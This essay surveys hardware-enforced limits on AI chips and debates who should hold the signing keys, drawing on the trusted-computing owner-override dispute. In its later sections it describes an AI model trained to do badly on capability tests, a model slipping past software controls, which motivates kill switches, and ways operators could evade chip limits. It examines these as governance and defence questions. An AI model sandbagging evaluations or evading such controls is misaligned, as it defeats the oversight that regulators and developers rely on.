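# Who holds the keys when limits on AI are enforced in hardware

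## What it means to hold the keys to a chip

A hardware-enforced limit restricts what a chip will compute, and the chip or its firmware enforces it even against the operator's wishes. Researchers and policy groups have proposed such limits for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Chips are an attractive place to enforce rules because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised processors, sometimes more than 100,000 for one developer, and only a few companies design and make them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that anyone can copy data and algorithms around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time.

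The key-holder can change or lift such a rule because they have the secret cryptographic signing key that a chip checks for before it accepts new rules, a licence or an exemption. The key-holder can be a person or an organisation, and need not be the owner, meaning whoever bought the chip. People have argued over who should hold the key since the early 2000s, when the computer industry planned new security hardware for personal computers under the name "trusted computing".

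### One firmware update, from signature to start-up

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a piece of hardware. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and almost all electronic devices contain firmware, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A modern chip usually accepts only firmware that carries a valid digital signature.

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that file but can't produce a new one. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes, a hash function first reduces the file to a short fingerprint *h*, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. The signer computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *N*, where *d* is the private key and "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. The checker computes *s*^*e* mod *N*, where *e* and *N* make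 up the public key, and confirms that the result is *h*. With the toy values *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a fingerprint of 4 gets the signature 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The check succeeds because 16^3 is 4,096, which leaves 4. Anyone who can factor *N* can work out *d*, and 33 is easily factored into 3 × 11, so real keys use an *N* far too long to factor. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, uses an *N* of about 3,000 binary digits for the firmware of its recent graphics processors (GPUs), and no published method can factor a number that long on any existing computer.

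Suppose Nvidia repairs a fault in that firmware. Its engineers compute the fingerprint of the finished file, sign it with the company's private key and publish the file with the signature. A data-centre operator installs the file and restarts the machine. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes what happens next on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A small separate processor inside the GPU starts first, from code in read-only memory that nobody can alter after manufacture. The driver, the program through which the host computer operates the GPU, sends this security processor a message containing the location of the new firmware, its fingerprint, a public key and the signature. If the signature passes the security processor's check, the processor starts the first piece of firmware, which authenticates and launches a larger piece,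 and the driver receives a success message. If the check fails, the driver receives an error and the firmware never runs.

There seems to be a hole in this. The public key arrives together with the firmware, so an attacker could write his own firmware, sign it with his own private key and enclose the public key that matches. The arithmetic would come out right. The designers of an open-source security chip discuss exactly this trick in OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, and they close the hole by checking signatures only against authorised public keys that the chip itself holds in write-once memory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open specification for data-centre chips, uses fuses for the same purpose. The manufacturer burns fingerprints of the permitted keys into the chip, and at every start the chip compares the key that came with the firmware against them. (AMD, Google,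 Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, as a slide presentation, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), records.)

The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds these keys, and nobody can change its contents after manufacture. Secure boot, the start-up procedure that depends on it, checks the signature on each stage of software before letting it run. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes both in Nvidia's products: a key fused onto the GPU, and a boot process that runs only firmware Nvidia has signed. The stored keys are public, so an attacker gains nothing by reading them, but one who replaced them with his own could make the chip run software he had signed.

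A chip also has to check the firmware's version, because old firmware still has a valid signature even if it has a known fault or predates a limit. If version 8 introduced a ban on some computation, an operator could otherwise avoid the ban by reinstalling version 7. The Caliptra specification therefore requires a mechanism that detects earlier versions and refuses to run those that are no longer authorised. If a signing key leaks, the specification also lets the chip treat that key as revoked and use the next one on its list.

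Secure boot restricts AI only if the firmware it protects contains a limit. The operator then cannot remove that limit without a signature he is unable to make.

The technology also doesn't determine whose signature that must be. In Nvidia's arrangement, the manufacturer holds the decisive key. Under Caliptra, both the vendor and the owner sign the firmware, and once the fingerprint of the owner's key is in the fuses, the chip will start only with both signatures. In the documentation for Open Se Cura, an open-source chip project, the chip maker's key protects the first updatable stage and the owner's key protects the next. Even then, buying the chip does not automatically give the buyer the owner's powers. Under the procedure in OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a new owner's keys take effect only after the chip's maker or current owner has signed them.

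### Reports, seals and enclosures

Three further techniques come up in almost every proposal.

Remote attestation is a chip's signed statement to a distant party about which software or rules it is running. The signing roles are reversed here, since the chip signs with its own private key and the outsider checks the signature. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, distinguishes the device that supplies the evidence, the verifier that appraises it and the party that relies on the verdict, such as a bank that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state. NVIDIA offers attestation for its GPUs to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schoen stressed that the certificate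 only identifies the software and does not judge it. The recipient decides how to act on that identification.

Sealed storage ties data to one machine and one program. The chip derives the decryption key partly from the identities of the computer and the software requesting it, so the key doesn't have to be stored on the disk. In Schoen's example of a private diary, a virus that copies the file to another computer cannot open it there, and a doctored version of the diary program cannot open it on the original computer. The same technique could lock a trained model on an AI chip so that it opens only under approved firmware, and an operator who replaced that firmware would lose access to the model.

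Signatures and seals are of little use if somebody can open the chip and rewire it. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it, and tamper-resistant if it makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. A tamper-respondent device acts when it detects an attack. It might delete its keys when someone opens the enclosure, as some commercial security modules already do, or destroy itself by blowing fuses or igniting a thin reactive layer on the silicon. False alarms that are rare on one chip would trigger these responses regularly in a cluster of thousands.

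Today's AI chips are much less secure than this. Nvidia's GPUs already verify their firmware and block old versions, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says these features are probably inadequate against an adversary with physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the scope of Nvidia's protection for data in use. A limit in present-day firmware would hold much better against software attacks than against physical attacks by someone with laboratory equipment.

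### Four powers

"Controlling" a chip can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement over hardware-enforced limits comes from confusing them.

Changing the rules means signing new firmware, or a new list of rules, that the chips will accept from then on. Exempting someone means signing a permission for one chip, customer or job while the rule still applies to everyone else. Stopping a chip can mean sending it a command. If the chip works only while it has an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, the issuer can also stop it by declining to renew the licence. Reading what the chip reports requires no signing key, but the reader must be one of the recipients and may need a key to decrypt the message.

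A chip can store different public keys for different purposes, so a designer could give these powers to four separate parties. The powers would not be fully independent, because anyone who can replace the firmware at will can also add an exemption, a stop command or a new address for the reports. The power to change the rules therefore tends to include the others, unless the unalterable part of the chip restricts what an update may do. Requiring updates also lets whoever signs them halt every chip that depends on them, by not signing any. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a secure enclosure with a supervising processor for AI chips, and suggests that the processor could block the chip unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so.

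Familiar devices already divide these powers in different ways. CNAS notes that a security module on the iPhone ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, which helps keep unauthorised apps off the phone. Apple makes those rules and grants exemptions, for instance to developers testing their own unfinished apps. But the customer can also stop others from using a lost phone by locking it from another device.

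A games console leaves the customer with less control. The manufacturer signs the system software, approves the games, and exempts studios by supplying them with development machines that run unapproved code. It can also ban a console from its online service, though a banned console will often still play games from a disc.

The company laptop is perhaps the most instructive of the three, because the person using it has almost no power over it. The check at start-up relies on certificates in the motherboard. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that many manufacturers preload these from operating system suppliers, including Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical. If the start-up software has no signature, or its certificate has been revoked, the boot process halts. The employer, as owner, typically decides which programs staff may install, grants an engineer wider rights, wipes the machine after a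 theft and reads its security reports. The software suppliers and the employer therefore share the power to set rules, and the employer has most of the remaining powers.

### A chip that refuses above 10^26 operations

A data-centre chip could have firmware that refuses to take part in any training run above 10^26 operations unless it has received a signed permission. The same threshold appeared in US Executive Order 14110, which O'Gara and colleagues cite. The order, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the federal government any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to report during or after the work and could in principle have ignored the order, whereas the chip would not do the computation without permission.

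No single chip could reach the limit in a practical amount of time. A processor that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would need about 116 days. The chips would therefore have to add up their work across a cluster, and Petrie and colleagues envisage devices that exchange authenticated messages and combine their counts.

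On this chip, a different party could hold each of the four powers. One might be able to lower the threshold to 10^25 or delete it. Another might sign a permission for a single run by a national laboratory without changing the threshold. A third might be able to shut down the whole cluster, including work that breaks no rule. A fourth might learn that a company's training run has just passed 9 × 10^25. A developer could reasonably accept one of these arrangements and oppose another.

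Four kinds of party could hold the keys. The owner has paid for the chip and bears the cost when it stops. The manufacturer already signs the firmware, so it would have the least to build. A government can claim a public mandate and is responsible for public safety in a way that a company is not. The fourth is a group of companies, states or both, whose members must agree. Petrie and colleagues leave the choice open, with options ranging from the owner alone to a quorum of states. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the enforcement mechanism unless several international parties have agreed to it, to guard against misuse by a single government.

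A manufacturer could avoid choosing a keyholder by writing the limit into read-only memory, or by destroying the signing key once the chips leave the factory. No one could then abuse or steal the key, but no one could repair the limit either. A fault in the code that counts operations would last as long as the chip. The threshold would also become outdated, because training methods change and dangerous capabilities may become achievable on cheaper hardware. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues want regulators to review rules of this kind at least once a year.

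The cryptography itself can also fail. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it does not show that any chip's signatures are affected. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to withstand quantum computers. The case still matters for a limit that nobody can change. If a signature scheme breaks, anyone who can forge a signature effectively holds the chip's key, and if the chip can check only that scheme, its owner cannot switch it to a better one. OpenTitan's designers hedge against this by combining an older scheme with a post-quantum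 one for secure boot.

A designer can reduce the problem by making some rules permanent, but any adjustable rules still need a key-holder. If only the owner holds the key to the 10^26 limit, the owner can lift the limit at any time. If someone else holds it, the limit depends on how well that party protects the key from theft, and on what it does when its own interest or a government order conflicts with the limit.

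## What limits on AI a chip could enforce

The ban on training runs above 10^26 operations is fairly hard to build into a chip. Most published designs start with something cruder, a chip that stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Others restrict how many chips can work together, or put a supervising processor next to the chip to apply more detailed rules.

### Licences that run out

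The term "operating licence" comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They propose putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence issued for that specific chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence at intervals. The paper sees export control as the main near-term use. The issuer would stop renewing licences if a buyer turned out to have acquired chips illegally or refused a legally required check on how they were being used.

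The owner decides which messages reach the chip, as Petrie and colleagues point out, so he could block a command from the issuer to switch off. A permission that expires unless renewed avoids this problem, because the owner would gain nothing by blocking the renewal.

A licence can also run out through use. O'Gara and colleagues, building on work at the research institute RAND, describe a licence that permits a set amount of work. A meter on the chip counts it down, and when nothing is left the chip slows down or stops. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, or data moved to and from memory. One argument for counting clock cycles instead, the ticks that pace a processor, is that they are relatively hard to falsify and track the work of training fairly well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a RAND scheme in which a GPU without a valid licence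 falls to 1% of its normal performance.

Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand programme, in which customers buy licences that unlock functions of a processor they have already bought. Intel holds the key and uses it to earn money. The programme is decent evidence that a licence check can work on a commercial chip, but weaker evidence that the check would withstand a buyer's determined attempt to break it.

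Neither kind of licence enforces the 10^26 rule by itself. The meter limits how much one chip does, but an operator with ten thousand licensed chips could use their whole allowance on a single forbidden run. The issuer therefore has to find out what the chips are doing before it renews their licences. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests issuing new licences only after auditors have received evidence that the operator is following the rules.

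### Limits on how chips connect

The chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange intermediate results. A limit on those exchanges would restrict large training runs without anyone having to inspect the computation. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, each chip communicates at high speed only with a fixed set of others, called a pod. In the other, authorised parties can raise or lower a cap on how many chips may connect.

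One proposal, which Ansari traces to a request for comment from the US Commerce Department, would hold traffic leaving a pod of chips below 1 gigabyte per second. Inside a pod, the fast links on Nvidia's H100 carry about 900 gigabytes per second, so communication between pods would be roughly 900 times slower. An owner could do whatever he liked within one pod, but if a chip failed, he would need an outside key-holder to admit the replacement. Admission could work through encryption. Every chip would encrypt what it sends, and whoever distributes the decryption keys would decide which chips can form a cluster.

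O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to get around such a limit. Operators might reroute traffic through the host computer's processor, though this would be slower. A few compromised chips could also pass averaged results between pods, so an attacker would need to break only those chips, whereas with licences he would have to break every chip he wanted to use.

The larger problem is that training methods need less and less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and the machines that trained one model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most capable systems. Still, a bandwidth limit based on today's training methods could be out of date within the chip's lifetime.

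### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single security module gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some ordinary piece of logic the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

A block starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the chip sends to an outside authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the work, and the chip's results become faulty. The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the next request contains a different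 random number.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari considers the budget of 40,000 tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches (brief disturbances of the power supply that make a check misfire) and against attackers who measure power use to extract secrets. The concern about glitches seems fair. The concern about power measurement has less force against Petrie's main design, because its blocks store only a public key and so hold no secret to extract. Even blocks twice the size would take up only about 1% of the chip, so the main expense is probably the design work.

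The most important feature for the question of who holds the keys is that Petrie would build the public key permanently into the wiring of each block. Whoever holds the matching private key would therefore have power over the chip for as long as it runs. Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser outside the paper's scope but mentions domestic regulators or the parties to a treaty as options. A manufacturer would have to settle that choice before making the first chip.

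### A supervisor inside the enclosure

FlexHEG, the enclosure and supervising processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, could apply far more specific rules. In its most robust form, the supervising processor sits on the only path by which data enters or leaves the AI chip, so it can observe and stop the traffic. It might cap the computation that goes into a model, require a licence only for large runs, stop a model from leaving a set of approved devices, or restrict where the chip operates. Petrie and Aarne think other firms could retrofit a version by replacing the network card, a part that Amazon already uses to isolate its cloud customers from one another.

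The owner could also impose a rule on himself. Under what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, he locks his chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and can't lift it until the period ends. The devices prove to others that he has done so. Two rival companies could each accept a limit this way on condition that the other did the same, with no outside rule-maker.

David "davidad" Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious design, in which devices would enforce an agreed ruleset without reporting to anyone. The ruleset would also restrict its own successors, so that even the key-holders could never add surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language, then write firmware that enforces the definition and can never be corrected.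 Without such firmware, the main protection against a bad update is requiring several parties to sign it.

### Counting operations across a cluster

The 10^26 rule requires each flexHEG device to track how many operations across the cluster went into the data it is handling. A single running total doesn't work because it can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it records 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

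Petrie and Aarne avoid the double counting with a log that has a separate entry for every source:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each device gives itself a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever a device sends data, it attaches its entire log.
4. The recipient adds any source that is new to it. If both logs contain the same source, it keeps the higher count.

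In the example, B's message lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. A has already recorded its own 2,000, so it adds B's 1,000 for a total of 3,000. If A had performed another 500 operations in the meantime, it would keep its own newer count of 2,500, and the total would be 3,500. Keeping the higher count is safe because a source's count never falls during a session.

Each entry takes 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a million sources take up 28 million bytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 megabytes. That is little compared with the gigabytes that chips in a training cluster already exchange. A record of every instruction in a cluster of a million chips would grow by about 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. The scheme is practical because the rule requires only one number from each chip. It assumes that each device can count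 its own chip's operations correctly, whether from the chip's performance counters, its code or its power use.

An operator might still try to reset the count by training a model to just under 10^26 operations, saving it, and loading the file into a new session as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. An auditor could inspect outside data and sign its hash, confirming for instance that people wrote it. Or the devices could impose a delay, accepting data only with proof that its hash already existed some months earlier. An auditor or a public blockchain could supply that proof. The devices could accept small amounts of data without these checks, but would log them so that they could not add up to a saved model.

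Suppose the wait is three months and a developer splits a run of 10^27 operations into ten runs of 10^26. After each run, the developer must save the model and wait before the devices will accept it again. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and arrive at a minimum of 30 months, but ten runs have only nine gaps, which makes 27 months of waiting. On 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, one run takes about 12 days and all ten take just under four months. The total is about 31 months, compared with just under four on the same cluster without the rule.

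So the rule slows a patient developer a great deal but doesn't stop them. It would also delay honest developers' new data by three months unless an auditor approved it. This gives the auditor a key too, because an auditor who signed a saved model as harmless text would exempt the developer from the limit without any change to the firmware.

### How much of this exists

Ansari reviewed the published proposals and sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness. Those in the top category are usable now, and all of them work from outside the chip. They include cloud billing records, power measurements, trade data, inspections and export controls. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

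| Design | Readiness according to Ansari | Key-holder its authors name |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Near-term if built on existing security features; requires R&D to resist a hostile state | The manufacturer or a regulator |
| Metered licence | Requires R&D | A licence provider, under national regulation or company policy |
| Networking limit | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size | "Authorized parties", otherwise unspecified |
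| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | Left open, with regulators or treaty states as options |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states |

Ansari based these ratings on a reading of the literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. FlexHEG may be slightly further along than its rating implies. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding. It also says that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power consumption, but this is still far from a sealed device that enforces rules.

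Time is another obstacle. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could harden the security of their chips in 18 months to four years. New chips then have to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add flexHEG to the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, but even the shortest estimate, counted from their April 2025 report, ends in late 2028. This is why they are interested in retrofits and firmware changes.

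Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that software or firmware may serve many of the same purposes as hardware mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne's survey of the options partly supports this. Software in a protected area of today's processors can already produce a signed record of the code that a training run used. This may be enough for a developer who wants to prove compliance with a rule, but it can't enforce the rule, because the developer can still run other software.

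A firmware update could go further by making existing chips periodically request authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, with no new hardware. This method is also vulnerable to physical attack, because a voltage glitch timed to the signature check can sometimes make a chip accept unapproved firmware. How much this matters depends on whom the rule is meant to bind. A cloud company under domestic law would find it hard to hide an attack on thousands of chips, but a state with its own laboratories might not need to hide it.

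Heim's point therefore seems right for much domestic regulation but weaker for agreements between rival states. Enforcing limits through firmware also leaves the signing key with the manufacturer, so a regulator who wanted to install a rule on Nvidia's chips would need Nvidia's signature.

### What a chip cannot see

Nearly all these limits restrict a quantity: operations, connections, or the time until a licence runs out. Quantities are attractive because a circuit can measure them, and limiting them is useful as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of computation, but this is becoming less true. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and that a model can become more capable by computing for longer when it answers. Petrie and colleagues add that a developer could combine several networks,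 each below the limit, into one larger system, and they would lower the threshold to allow for this.

Even a perfect count would not show what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if somebody uses flexHEG devices to search a computer system for vulnerabilities, the devices cannot detect whether he means to repair them or exploit them. Misuse depends on what people do with a result after it has left the chip. A device can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only if the computations themselves differ, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal rests partly on the hope that researchers will learn to describe such differences.

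Some rules fall between quantity and purpose because they govern how a developer trains or runs a model. FlexHEG devices could require regular tests for dangerous capabilities and block further training if the model scores too high. They could also block a powerful model from running without certain safeguards. These rules come closer to what regulators care about, but they are easier to cheat. A developer might train the model to do badly on the test, a problem that Petrie and colleagues call very difficult and unsolved.

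Software classifiers, which try to recognise forbidden work from its outward signs, have a similar weakness. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work. An operator who does not mind being caught could keep altering a forbidden job until it got past the classifier.

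*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking what an AI system tries to do, without changing the AI chip. In the paper's main example, an AI drives a car but has no direct connection to the steering or brakes, so it sends each command to a separate controller. There, an enforcement module compares the command with a list of rules, such as the largest steering angle that might be allowed at the current speed. If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with a safe command or with no action.

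Specialists would write the rules and a public body, such as a traffic agency, would approve them. To sign the rules, the signer plugs a USB device containing the private key into an offline computer. The module accepts only rules with a valid signature. Wang and colleagues also allow for requiring several signers. A second key protects the module's own code and deserves as much attention as the first, because whoever holds it could replace the module with one that ignores the rules.

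The experiments were small. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a modest language model from 2024, to find routes across grid maps, with ten maps of each size and ten attempts per map. Without the module, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on 3 × 3 grids, 70% on 5 × 5 and 10% on 7 × 7. With the module, which rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for new ones, it succeeded every time. Part of the gain must come from the feedback and the extra tries. The route-finding test shows little about a hostile AI, because the language model was making mistakes and not trying to escape. In separate tests, the computer did not load a module or a set of rules that the researchers had tampered with, and it blocked another program that tried to reach the controls directly.

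Wang and colleagues also give a formal proof that the AI cannot get round the rules, however intelligent it is. The proof excludes physical attacks and assumes that signatures and hash functions are secure. It also assumes that people can write rules under which every permitted command is acceptable. This is at least plausible for a steering wheel, because there are few commands and a sensor can measure the speed. Nobody has such rules for a system that writes software or answers questions about biology. The method therefore suits machines with few controls and does not cover the vulnerability search.

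Another response is to have a person decide when to use a switch, instead of relying on the chip to recognise misuse. In September 2025 Richard Ho, the head of hardware at OpenAI, called for kill switches built into the hardware that runs AI, because he was concerned that a model might get round software controls. If the danger is a model escaping its owner's control, the owner of the chips could hold the key, since they would want the switch to work and would not block the command. Somebody else has to hold the key when the switch is meant to guard against the owner's own plans.

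Petrie and colleagues classify licences and similar controls as discretionary because they let an authority act on facts that the device cannot observe. A fixed rule, such as stopping at 10^26 operations, applies equally to every customer until someone changes it. If a chip instead stops when its key-holder thinks a customer is dangerous, it can be used against far more kinds of misuse, including those that no circuit could detect, but only the key-holder's judgement protects the customer.

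## Whether the owner should be able to override the limits

An owner who held the key to a chip's limits would not have to rely on anyone else's judgement. Campaigners asked for something similar in personal computers more than twenty years ago, during the dispute over trusted computing. Their case was strong for home PCs but is weaker for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, partly for reasons that appear in the campaigners' own writing.

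### The owner as an attacker

Two projects set off the dispute. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry consortium that later became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), specified a small security chip for PCs called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Microsoft was developing Palladium, a set of changes to Windows that would use such hardware. In *Descartes' God has failed and Thompson's Satan rules our computers*, a 2020 issue of his newsletter Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow recalls that a Microsoft team presented the idea in 2002 at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where he then worked.

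Seth Schoen, the foundation's technologist, approved of much of the plans, including memory that even the operating system could not read and a protected path from the keyboard to a program, which would stop software from recording what people type. He also rejected a popular rumour that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved programs.

Schoen objected that the design of remote attestation in effect treated the owner as an attacker. A report that the software had changed would look the same whether a virus had changed it or the owner had done so on purpose. The owner could decline to send a report or switch the TPM off, but could not alter the report's content.

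Schoen worried about what companies would do with attestation reports. Some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got round this by setting another browser to identify itself as Internet Explorer. Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, saw this as an override that people already had. *Owner Override IV* (Bechtold, 2004) listed Safari, Opera and Konqueror among the browsers that offered it. Attestation would end this workaround, because a site that insisted on a report would receive "the whole truth or a highly suspicious 'No Comment'", as Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*.

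### How to send a false report

Schoen's remedy was owner override, which would let a physically present owner make the machine attest to software it is not running. An early version appeared in October 2002 in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*. It dealt mainly with sealed storage and would have let owners read data that a program had locked on their own machines. Schoen built it on a signal that TCPA and Palladium already required, which showed that a command came from a physical action at the machine and not from software. A year later he applied the same idea to attestation.

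The TPM has registers that record what the computer has started. Before each program runs, the start-up code computes its fingerprint, and the TPM combines this with what the register already holds:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint)

Software can add to a register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the register ends up with the expected value only if the expected programs started in the expected order.

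Suppose a bank accepts only Windows with Internet Explorer, and a customer uses Linux with another browser. The bank asks her computer for a signed report. Ordinarily the TPM signs the real register values, and the bank turns her away. With owner override, she presses a button on the machine, enters her owner credentials and chooses the values that Windows with Internet Explorer would have produced. The TPM signs those values with its usual key, so the bank cannot tell that the report is false.

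A virus cannot press the button and does not have the credentials. If it alters the owner's software, the register values change, and the bank can detect this. The report therefore takes on a new meaning. According to Schoen's comments to the consortium, *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles* (2004), it would show that the software had not changed without the owner's knowledge and consent.

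But if the customer chooses the values while a virus is already on her machine, her false report hides the virus too. In *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms*, Kursawe and Stüble (2003) proposed a version that prevents this. The owner registers one particular configuration, and the TPM substitutes other values only when it has measured exactly that configuration. A virus would change the measurement, so the TPM would not make the substitution.

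Schoen also suggested simpler ways to achieve this, such as giving the owner the private key that the TPM uses to sign its reports, so that she could sign whatever she liked.

### The argument and its critics

Schoen starts by arguing that computer owners usually benefit when outsiders do not know what software their computers run. His main example is Samba, a free file server whose developers worked out Microsoft's file-sharing protocol by studying it. Windows computers connect to Samba as if it were a Microsoft server. If Windows could require an attestation of the server's software before connecting, Microsoft could shut Samba out.

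The anonymous blog Unlimited Freedom replied in *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) that companies may never offer some services if they cannot trust customers' machines with their data. The right comparison is therefore between more services with attestation and fewer without it. This point is fair, and probably stronger for AI chips than it was for PCs, because a government that could verify a limit might allow exports it would otherwise ban.

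The TPM's defenders also said that nobody had to send a report. Unlimited Freedom added that if the terms were so bad, some company would win customers by offering better ones. Schoen answered that a business will demand attestations if it expects its rivals to gain from demanding them. He mocked the consortium's example of a bank that might not stay solvent for long without attestation, since no bank was using it at the time. Which side is right depends on how much competition there is. The security engineer Ross Anderson developed this concern into a wider argument against trusted computing.

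A more technical objection is that Schoen blamed the wrong feature for lock-in. Unlimited Freedom considered sealed storage the main cause, because it can stop every rival program from opening a customer's files. In *Owner Override*, Bechtold described how a company could exclude rival programs without attestation by sealing a secret to its own program and serving only programs that could supply it. Schoen had acknowledged that sealed storage could worsen the problem, but his 2003 proposal covers only attestation reports. An override for AI chips would have the same gap if it let the owner send false reports but not open a model sealed to the approved firmware.

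The argument for owner override ends with the claim that security survives the change, and critics were partly right to dispute it. Unlimited Freedom compared owner override to fixing certificates by letting anyone forge them, and thought it would be simpler to drop attestation. That overstates the problem, because only the owner can produce a false report. A company that owns its employees' laptops still gets true reports from them, since the employees do not have its credentials. But the comparison is accurate for anyone who distrusts the owner. Bechtold listed content protection and every other service that has to guard against malicious users, and *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* (Bechtold, 2003) added projects that spread a calculation over many strangers' computers.

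Schoen conceded that owner override would not stop cheating in online games and would disappoint developers who want to trust a remote computer while distrusting its owner. He thought the tradeoff worthwhile because PCs had never offered that kind of trust, so nobody would lose anything they had. A hardware-enforced limit on AI, however, depends on that same kind of trust.

The computer scientist Edward Felten objected to the 2002 version in Freedom to Tinker's *Schoen*, because people other than the owner often have physical access to a machine. Schoen's later version addresses this by requiring the owner's credentials as well as a physical action. Felten wrote in Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) that this version would largely remove the downside of trusted computing.

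One reader commented there that nobody needed the feature, because hobbyists would soon sell hardware modifications that did the same thing, as they had for games consoles. Another replied that hardware attacks cost far more than software ones and might break copyright law, and that people should not have to attack their own computers to control them. The expense would matter a lot for AI chips, since an operator might have to modify thousands.

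### Keeping the report true but limiting its use

Bechtold doubted that a technical fix was the only answer and proposed a legal rule as an alternative. Under this rule, companies would always receive true reports and could refuse to deal with a machine for security reasons, but not to exclude a competitor. AOL, for example, could not have kept Yahoo's program off its messaging service if that program was equally secure. He found a precedent in the settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which let the company withhold some technical information to protect security but not to prevent competition.

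He saw two weaknesses in his own idea. Some countries, especially the United States, were unlikely to pass such a rule soon, and companies could easily present an anti-competitive refusal as a security measure. In 2004 comments that support the second worry, Schoen argued that almost any aim can count as a security goal, because security always means protecting somebody's interests against somebody else, and people disagree about whose interests to protect.

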